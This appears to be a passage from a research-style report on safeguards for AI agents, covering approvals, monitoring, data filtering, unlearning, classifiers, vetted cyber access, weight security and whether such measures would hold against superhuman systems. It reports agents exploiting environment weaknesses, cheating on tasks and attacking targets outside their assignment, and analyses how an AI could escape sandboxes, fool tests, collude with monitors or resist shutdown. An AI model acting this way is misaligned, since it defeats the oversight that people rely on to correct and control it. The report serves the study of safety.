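Human approval is probably the easiest safeguard to ruin by overuse. Suppose the coding agent asks for permission 200 times a day and a programmer spends 20 seconds on each request, or 67 minutes in total. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the programmer sees a harmful one about every five working days. People in this position would probably stop reading carefully. This is called approval fatigue, and it can leave a company worse off than having no approvals if managers believe that somebody is checking.

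If the company asks only about actions that it can't reverse, the programmer might get four requests a day. Spending two minutes on each, six times as long, would take eight minutes in total. The other 196 actions go ahead without a person's approval, which is safe only if the sandbox, the permissions and the backups can limit the damage from them. Approval therefore works best as a supplement to those measures.

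OpenAI says its expanded monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If OpenAI monitored half of its total computing use, the overhead would be 10% of that total. This is substantial, but a company that has had to stop training because of its agents' behavior may find it well worth it. OpenAI also acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow the release of its models.

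Restrictions also make agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't read the latest instructions for a payment library, and one that isn't allowed to see the reservation system might never find the fault. An employee who loses an afternoon this way will be tempted to widen the agent's permissions, and may forget to narrow them again. The restrictions will last only if someone does the dull administrative work of keeping a well-stocked store of approved packages and granting extra access for an hour at a time.

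*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI's account of one long-running model, shows how a developer can limit autonomy without removing it entirely. The model kept trying when it met barriers that would usually have stopped earlier models, and this persistence led it to find and exploit weaknesses in its environment. OpenAI reports that it paused its employees' access after seeing failures that its existing tests had not captured. It built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and gave users more visibility and control.

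The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, welcomes the decision to pause but thinks it is a bad sign that this counts as good news. He also warns that a developer that keeps patching the latest problem will end up with a much larger one. OpenAI can reasonably reply that each failure improved its tests, and that limited use revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. But the restrictions in this section don't change an agent's abilities. If the ticket company gives its agent access to the live payment system next year because nothing has gone wrong, the company will depend much more on the agent's abilities and inclinations.

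## Limiting dangerous abilities and who can use them

Developers can also change a model's abilities and inclinations. They can leave dangerous material out of its training data, try to remove knowledge it already has, train it to behave better, or put a filter between it and its users. Most of these measures hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attacker's, so developers have begun to give vetted users more access than everyone else.

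### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most direct way to keep a language model from learning about a subject is to remove texts on that subject from its training data before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology related to weapons. They had a language model draw up a list of telltale terms, such as "pathogen", from about 24,000 scientific documents. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a classifier, a small program that judged whether the document was really about the unwanted topics. More than 90% of documents never needed this second check, so the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training required. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with at least two listed terms, about 8% of the total.

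O'Brien and colleagues then trained models from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered text and tested them on fairly harmless biology that is close to the dangerous kind. On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did about as badly as someone guessing. They did no measurably worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. Measuring ignorance was surprisingly hard, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46% on the original test. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

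People who have a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, can train the model further (fine-tuning) to teach it what the developer left out. The more important result is that the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this isn't a large amount in absolute terms, but they suspect that an attacker would have more trouble finding good text than computing power, since the research collection they used cost over $200,000 to produce.

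The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers gave it to them. This is a serious weakness of filtering for agents with a search tool, which can look up the information themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could use the same search tool without the model. That is true, but the agent could still save that person a great deal of reading.

Removing whole documents also wastes good text, because a useful textbook may contain one bad page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest filtered model handled medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole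 documents. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the leading models are far larger. The filtered models also learned to decline medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones, although some researchers had feared that a model must understand a danger to refuse to help with it.

Filtering would harm vaccine researchers in particular, because a model trained without documents about dangerous viruses would be less useful to them, and its developer can't restore the knowledge by changing a setting. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a version of the model that can search a database of the missing documents. Filtering seems much less suitable for cybersecurity, because a model needs knowledge of how software fails in order to repair it, and that knowledge appears in a great deal of ordinary writing about programming.

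### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model forget one subject and keep everything else it learned. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and preserves that activity when the text is harmless. Circuit breaking takes far less computation than training a new model, and it worked about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary tests.

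Unlearning mostly seems to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Researchers can check this by making a model unlearn a set of facts and then teaching it only some of them again. If the others come back too, they must still have been in the model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation in which leading methods left over 88% of the knowledge recoverable. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods. Some slowed relearning, but none prevented it. Newer methods leave less to recover, so this may improve.

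People can even undo unlearning by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering kept working. A hospital that adapts a downloaded model to its own paperwork could therefore remove a safeguard without knowing it.

Unlearning is more useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where outsiders can't retrain it freely. It also complements filtering, because circuit breaking made models worse at using dangerous passages they were given. But unlearning can damage related knowledge that biologists or programmers need. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood every combination of attacks.

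### Training a model to behave

Behavioral training changes a model's inclinations and leaves its abilities mostly unchanged. The developer shows the model examples of good responses, or rewards good behavior and penalizes bad behavior. Behavioral training is especially relevant to unauthorized actions, because an agent can exceed its scope with ordinary skills, such as the ability to delete a file.

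In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that agents can do some of this work themselves. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, power seeking, cheating on tasks, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions planted in data. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, sent the result to a separate program for scoring, and then tried to do better. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

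The score measured how much of the room for improvement a method used:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that went from 60% to 70% on a safety test would have closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the shares and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on only the easiest test. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

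For all ten behaviors, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents had never optimized for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But in two comparisons on sycophancy, the habit of giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the behaviors. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. But the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best idea came from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. The results still suggest that agents can cheaply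 test many ideas for people to refine.

Another experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its usual safety training. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated test of its behavior, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full training. The test covered only the ten behaviors that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace the rest of that training.

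The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. None of these attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They caution that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

The problem is harder when no test can distinguish good safety research from bad. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents could produce convincing research with errors that neither they nor people notice, leaving a developer wrongly confident in its next model. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing behaviors with established tests. Their approach should help most with known faults such as cheating, which contributed to the attack on Hugging Face, and least with faults that nobody has thought to measure.

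OpenAI reports large gains from its own training. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also stayed within its assigned task in tests where Sol tried to reach forbidden decoy targets 56% of the time, with its production safeguards off. These are OpenAI's own tests, and about one prohibited request in twelve still succeeded. But a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in AISI's simulation, so good behavior in one set of tests evidently doesn't guarantee it in another.

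### Classifiers that block requests

A developer can also have a separate classifier read each conversation and stop the model from answering when the content looks dangerous. This doesn't depend on the model itself refusing. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content to allow and block.

The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), refused about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points, and added about 23% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) made the system much cheaper by checking conversations in two stages, similar to how OpenAI monitors agents' work. The new classifier also reads each answer together with the request that led to it, because a harmful answer can look harmless on its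 own.

In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of conversations. People then spent over 1,700 hours trying to get past it and obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight target questions in the detail an unprotected model would give. This is strong evidence that the system can stop casual misuse, but weaker evidence that it can stop a patient expert, because experts working outside the main trial had defeated an earlier version of the two-stage system.

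The low average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fall across users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 1,000 is about practical virology and that half of all flags fall on those conversations. In a million conversations, the classifier would flag 500, and 250 of these would be among the 1,000 about virology. Virologists would lose a quarter of those conversations, while other users would lose about one in 4,000 of theirs.

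Many security workers already face high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A classifier can recognize a question about nerve agents fairly easily, but a request to break into a company's server looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or from someone the company hired to test its defenses.

### More access for vetted users

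If the content of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, the developer can check who is asking. How easily it can then lift a safeguard depends on where the safeguard sits:

| Safeguard | How to lift it for a trusted user | Does it survive if others get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Supply the missing documents | Partly, since others must teach the model the subject |
| Unlearning | Offer a separate model | Usually not for long |
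| Behavioral training | Offer a separate model | Usually not for long |
| Classifier | Switch it off | No, since others can run the model without it |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of the company's Daybreak program for cybersecurity defenders. Daybreak Blue gives approved users general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that can block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red gives them a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialized security tasks.

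OpenAI compared them on a set of advanced requests, such as developing a working attack from several flaws. Sol answered 1.5% of them with the outer filters on and 2.0% with the filters off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. Nearly all the refusals of these requests therefore came from Sol's training, and a defender who needed this kind of help would have gained very little from Blue. OpenAI chose the requests for their difficulty, so the figures don't measure how often Sol refuses everyday security work. They also don't measure the quality of the answers. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on another test, of finding flaws and reporting them well.

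Applicants have to verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about their work. From September 2026, individual users also need a physical security key, which makes a stolen password harder to use. These checks address misuse but don't stop a vetted user's agent from exceeding its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards bring risks from the model's own behavior as well as from misuse. It strongly encourages customers to have a system review risky actions before the agent takes them, and advises them to run security work in a sandbox.

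OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, which had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a plan to give the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers first, then extend them through Daybreak Blue. The testers include the American government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI wouldn't name the companies (Fortune, 2026). Everyone else gets a model with stronger restrictions, which OpenAI warned might treat legitimate activity as misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

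Giving defenders access first makes sense, but a small hospital is less likely to get it than a large bank, even though the hospital's defenses are probably worse. OpenAI's partner program may help, since it lets approved security companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco build the models into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. The hospital could then benefit by using those products, without applying for access itself.

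Approval can also come too late. Hugging Face needed help with an attack that was already under way, and a defender in that position can't wait weeks for someone to check its credentials. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in deciding who counts as a trusted defender, since Fortune reports that the company sees security sales as a critical source of revenue. These problems don't make restricted access a bad idea, but it would be easier to trust if OpenAI published its criteria and how many applicants it rejects.

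### Protecting the weights

All these restrictions fail if someone steals the model's weights. The thief could run the model on other computers, without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or account checks, and could fine-tune it to stop refusing. Theft would also eliminate whatever head start the developer had given defenders.

Developers can protect a model's weights from theft by letting very few employees and programs access them, encrypting them when they are not in use, requiring two people to approve any copy, and limiting how fast data can leave the servers. The speed limit works because weights are large files. At one gigabyte a second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. At one megabyte a second, it would take about 11.6 days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing.

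Weight security is one of the easier measures to justify because it doesn't change the model's answers, so it has almost no effect on ordinary users. It does slow down the developer's own researchers when they have to wait for permission to run an experiment, and it does nothing about abilities that another company is about to give away.

### Four to seven months behind

Restrictions on a closed model gain time until someone publishes an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates this lag at four to seven months. AISI matched open models with the older closed models closest to them in performance. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated corporate network, it got about as far as Claude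 Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

AISI has more confidence in the four-month figure because it is based on many more tasks. Neither figure is a forecast, and AISI doesn't know whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. It may also have slightly overestimated the delay, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. If the same delay applied to Astra, whose restricted release OpenAI announced at the start of September, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027.

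An attacker with such a model would face few obstacles. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of open models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without objecting. Open models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimates that a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that network, but an attacker could make about 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

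### Can people patch their software in time?

Whether four to seven months is enough depends on how quickly people repair their software. Suppose that a closed model finds a serious flaw in a program that a million computers run. The program's makers take a month to publish a fix, and after that, half of the computers that still have the flaw install it every two months. These times are assumptions, and real ones vary enormously. If an equally capable open model appears after t months, the share of computers that still have the flaw is

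2^(−(t − 1)/2).

The share is about 35%, or 350,000 computers, after four months and 12.5% after seven. The table also shows how the share changes with different assumptions, and what would happen if the old ten-month delay still applied.

| Assumption | Unpatched after 4 months | After 7 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 35% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| Defenders get the closed model two months late | 71% | 25% | 8.8% |
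| Half of the remaining computers update every month | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| One computer in ten can never update | 42% | 21% | 14% |

With a four-month delay, updating computers twice as fast leaves 12.5% of them exposed, the same share as extending the delay by three months. If defenders have to wait two months for access, twice as many computers are exposed. A delay of any length doesn't help computers that can never be updated, such as an old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Their owners have to disconnect or replace them.

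The example is optimistic in some ways. A published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so some of them will attack unpatched computers without waiting for a better open model. The example also covers only one software flaw, while OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 in the core of one popular operating system that could give an attacker greater control of a computer. If the system's maintainers could check and fix 25 a month, fixing 400 would take 16 months. To finish within four months, they would have to work four times as fast.

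Finding flaws faster is of limited use if the people who fix them, many of whom are volunteers, can't keep up. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project tries to help them. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber*, more than 30 open-source projects have joined, including Python and cURL, a tool for transferring data. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check the reported flaws, remove duplicates and write fixes before the maintainers see them.

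### Restricting access or building resilience

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a closed model's release and the spread of its abilities an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could help terrorists cause catastrophes and that society isn't ready, but she rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments try to keep such abilities out of people's hands indefinitely. Their plan would track advanced chips, lock down model weights and build safeguards into models.

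Toner's objection rests on the falling cost of any given ability. The best model in the world gets more expensive to build every year, so a government can watch the few companies able to build one. But once somebody has built a model with a particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, others can reproduce that skill for less and less money. Toner says a task that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. To keep the skill restricted, a government would eventually have to monitor an enormous number of ordinary computers.

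The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Control was possible partly because bombs require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck once a model is public.

Toner would use the buffer to prepare. For cybersecurity, her examples include training the people who run power and water systems, building new AI tools into widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing treatments that work against many viruses. She stresses that she isn't an expert in either field and that these are only sketches. An earlier version of the idea appears in *Societal Adaptation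 to Advanced AI* (2024), which presents adaptation as a crucial complement to changing what AI systems can do.

Supporters of restriction can reply that the buffer has become very short, and that few water companies could replace their equipment even in ten months. Toner concedes that progress may be too fast for her strategy to prevent a catastrophe. She also favors limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, so the two sides are closer on what to do over the next year than over the next decade.

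Besides being hard to stop, open models have benefits. AISI points out that organizations can run them privately without sending data to a developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research requires access to the weights, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study filtering. When commercial models refused to help Hugging Face, its staff turned to an open model. But a mistaken release is harder to reverse than a mistaken restriction, which is a good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing its weights.

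The best mix probably differs between cybersecurity and biology. In cybersecurity, defenders need nearly the same skills as attackers and can fix many flaws within months, so it seems sensible to restrict access briefly and spend heavily on patching. In biology, fewer people need the most dangerous knowledge, and vaccines and protective equipment can take years to prepare. Data filtering is therefore more attractive in biology, especially for open models, which would remain useful for almost everything else. But filtering works only if every developer near the frontier does it, because a single careless one could release the missing knowledge to everybody.

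Toner limits her argument to misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to powerful tools in the wrong hands, but none of dealing with machines smarter and more capable than themselves. She is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against such machines.

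## Whether these safeguards would work on superhuman systems

Nearly all the safeguards described so far rely on the limits of today's agents. They are capability-dependent, meaning that they work only while the agent cannot find a flaw, deceive a reviewer or persuade an operator. A sandbox with an undiscovered flaw, for example, works only until an agent finds the flaw. A backup disk in a locked drawer is much less capability-dependent, because someone would have to be persuaded to plug it in before the agent could erase it.

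The failure rate of such a safeguard depends on the agent as well as the safeguard. Suppose that a sandbox has 20 flaws and an agent has a chance s of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^20.

When s is 1%, the agent has an 18% chance of getting out. When s is 10%, it has an 88% chance of escaping the same sandbox. If the developer fixes 18 of the 20 flaws, the better agent's chance falls to 19%, about the same as the weaker agent's before the fixes. But once s reaches 90%, the agent has a 99% chance of getting out through the remaining two flaws. Good engineering can therefore make up for a moderate gain in ability, but a sandbox for a very capable agent needs to have almost no flaws.

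| Safeguard | Assumption | Ability that would break it | What might remain useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can't defeat the permission checks or talk someone into widening its access | Finding unknown flaws, persuasion | Systems with no connection to the agent |
| Sandbox and network limits | The agent can't find a way out | Finding unknown flaws | Physical separation from other computers |
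| Human approval | The approver understands what the action will do | Deception, or plans too complex to check | Refusing whole types of action |
| Backups | The agent can't reach the copies, and copies can undo the harm | Corrupting data slowly, or causing harm outside computers | Offline copies, whatever caused the loss |
| Monitoring | Misconduct looks different from normal work | Disguise, or collusion with the monitor | Unalterable records for investigators |
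| Shutdown | The agent runs only where staff can stop it, and they are willing to | Copying itself, persuasion | Stopping weaker agents |
| Data filtering | The agent can't look up or work out what is missing | Original scientific reasoning | Keeping knowledge from weaker models |
| Behavioral training | Graders can tell good behavior from bad | Behaving well only when graded | Good habits, if they carry over |
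| Classifiers and vetted access | Danger comes from users, in requests that a filter can recognize | Acting without a user's request | Protection against misuse |
| Weight security | The agent won't help to steal its own weights | Finding unknown flaws, recruiting insiders | Limits on how fast data can leave |

The last column is informed guesswork. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses, even for current systems.

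Some abilities appear in several rows. An agent that could persuade almost anyone could get wider permissions, win approval for harmful actions and talk staff out of shutting it down. A single superhuman ability could therefore make several safeguards fail at once (a common-cause failure).

Monitoring has an advantage here because developers can improve the monitors as the agents improve. Shah and colleagues think AI-assisted overseers could supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, though perhaps not a superintelligence.

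In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine seven methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and rate four as vulnerable if AI ability became extreme or jumped suddenly. Human feedback fails when people can't tell whether an answer is true. Feedback from another AI system, or training by a weaker one, can fail if the new system is too far ahead of its teacher. In debate, two systems argue before a human judge, who might eventually be no more able to follow them than a gorilla could follow a debate between people.

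Dung and Mai are more hopeful about adjusting the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They expect this to work at any level of ability, although it might fail if a model became deceptive early in training. Their ratings come from theoretical analysis, not experiments, so the ratings are more useful for finding shared weaknesses than for predicting which method would succeed.

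### Testing before failure is fatal

The strongest doubts about work at this stage come from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superintelligence at all. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, divides AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone or resist correction. They argue that developers can watch their methods fail and try again only before that point, so the methods must already work when AI reaches it. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

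The argument assumes that someone will eventually build AI that could take over. Many critics of the book accept this, so the dispute is mostly about how much developers can learn beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker systems provide poor evidence of how superhuman ones would behave, because weaker systems have different options. They imagine testing a colleague's fitness to be dictator by giving him pretend power over a town. He may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, which is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI system into believing that it can seize power, but a system they can fool differs from one that understands its position and sees a real opportunity. A system's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent or builds its own successors.

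Safeguards that have worked on weaker AI agents could still fail on superhuman ones. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions, but they would be badly wrong for a delivery made at close to the speed of light. The warning signs, such as a small anomaly in Mercury's orbit, were easy to dismiss beside so many correct predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that engineers sometimes get a space probe right the first time, but only with strong theories and a solid understanding of the work, which they think AI researchers lack.

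This shows that the evidence will be indirect, but not that the methods will probably fail. In the discussion of *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, one commenter points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Changed conditions matter only if they affect something the machine depends on. Others reply that gaining the ability to take over is such a change, because it gives a system with bad goals its first reason to act on them. Argument alone can't settle this, and being very confident either way seems unreasonable.

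Partly effective safeguards can also create false confidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of models would hide bad intentions and that a well-behaved model passes the safety tests 95% of the time. If models with bad intentions lie poorly and pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is hiding bad intentions from 20% to 5%. If they learn to lie well and pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance only to 19%. The share of all models that pass also rises from 80% to 94%, so the developer sees better results even though the tests have become nearly useless.

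### The proposal for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should stop trying to build superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, have written a detailed plan for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers want global enforcement because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

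The agreement would limit the number of calculations a developer can use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. To enforce them, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

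The agreement would also prohibit some research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the reduction reaches a factor of 100 after

log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years.

Without limits on research, a developer could then use 10²² calculations, an amount that requires no approval, to match what 10²⁴ calculations achieve now. A single discovery could shorten that time.

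Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and agreed on methods for superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the work. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would sacrifice benefits, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. They also think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of such abuse, since a few people could end up controlling a superintelligence.

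A halt makes sense as a response to a danger that can't be tested in advance, if governments can enforce it and use the time well. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet. Secret projects are another serious weakness, because they would let the least careful countries take the lead from the most careful. A milder statement from July 2026, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted, calls only for the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

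A halt also wouldn't replace the safeguards in this report, such as limits on an agent's access. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, including ones that have already attacked other organizations. Scher and colleagues warn that if someone trains a model whose use can cause catastrophic harm, governments would need more invasive controls on its use as well as on training.

A narrower alternative is to avoid combining the most dangerous traits. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the hardest to align or control. Developers can limit at least one of these traits, and many everyday tasks, such as summarizing a document, don't require the most intelligent model. But this works only if people accept the loss in performance, which Dung and Mai call a safety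 tax. Building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be very safe, but few developers would accept such a large loss.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind plans to correct its safeguards as it goes. This plan depends on the more optimistic assumption that AI systems' general ability won't jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort behind it, which Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity.

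Some surprises are compatible with this, provided they aren't too large, frequent or general. A model shouldn't go in a single step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. A sudden gain in a narrow skill is less dangerous, because the model's other weaknesses will still hinder a complex plan.

The evidence for approximate continuity is fairly good for broad measures of ability. Shah and colleagues cite research that predicted combined benchmark scores to within 20 percentage points when computing power rose tenfold. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases where scores jumped from the level of guessing to over 90%, and their examples involved roughly a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* also reports that progress has been more incremental than some people feared, which has let researchers improve their methods as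 they go.

But steady improvement at each step of a task can produce a sudden jump in how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose that a single mistake ends a 32-step attack like the one in AISI's simulated network. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 3% of the time (0.9³²), while one that is 99% reliable succeeds 72% of the time. A developer that tracks individual steps could foresee the jump, but one that counts only completed attacks might not. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, since often only success at the whole task matters in practice. They also warn that someone might find a new way to make a model already in public use much more capable, giving many people the new ability before anyone has tested it for safety.

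Even if AI ability grows smoothly, there may still be a point at which a mistake becomes impossible to correct, which is the division Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Shah and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Their assumption of continuity is a good reason to think the more modest claim that developers can update safeguards for the next few generations of AI is true.

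Barak gives a stronger version of the gradual view. He expects AI systems with bad goals to cause increasingly large failures well before they could take over the world. Today's systems aren't perfect at anything, so he finds it implausible that they would hide their intentions perfectly. He also expects there to be many systems from competing companies, which would have to cooperate very well to leave no trace. A halt would stop the company Barak works for, but he doesn't predict that all will go well. He writes that people could have many chances to get AI safety right and still waste them all.

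One commenter gives an example of how a gradual rise in ability could lead to a sudden change in behavior. Suppose an AI system's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the estimate reaches 23%. It would behave well for 22 days and then attack. Testers might fool it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, but it would then have a real 18% chance of succeeding.

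Whether this is realistic depends on how patient and consistent AI systems are. The attack on Hugging Face supports Barak's view, because the agents left plenty of evidence and pursued a passing score rather than a long-term plan. But OpenAI had missed the significance of earlier warnings, and people could waste their chances in the same way.

### Using AI to make AI safe

If AI speeds up its own development, people may be too slow to update the safeguards without help. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that AI could build ever more capable AI while safety still relies on slow and scarce human researchers. He therefore wants to use AI that people can trust to help make each new generation safe, a project he calls "AI for AI safety".

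He focuses on building AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, since anyone who could do that could also build the AI researchers. It may be much easier, and the AI researchers would work far faster than people.

The main difficulty in automating safety research is checking the work. Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof. In an early example, Chen and colleagues' agents found better training methods to address ten known kinds of bad behavior. Conceptual research is harder to automate because people often have no better way to check it than thinking about it, and experts already disagree about which work is good. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments will improve the methods for checking conceptual research.

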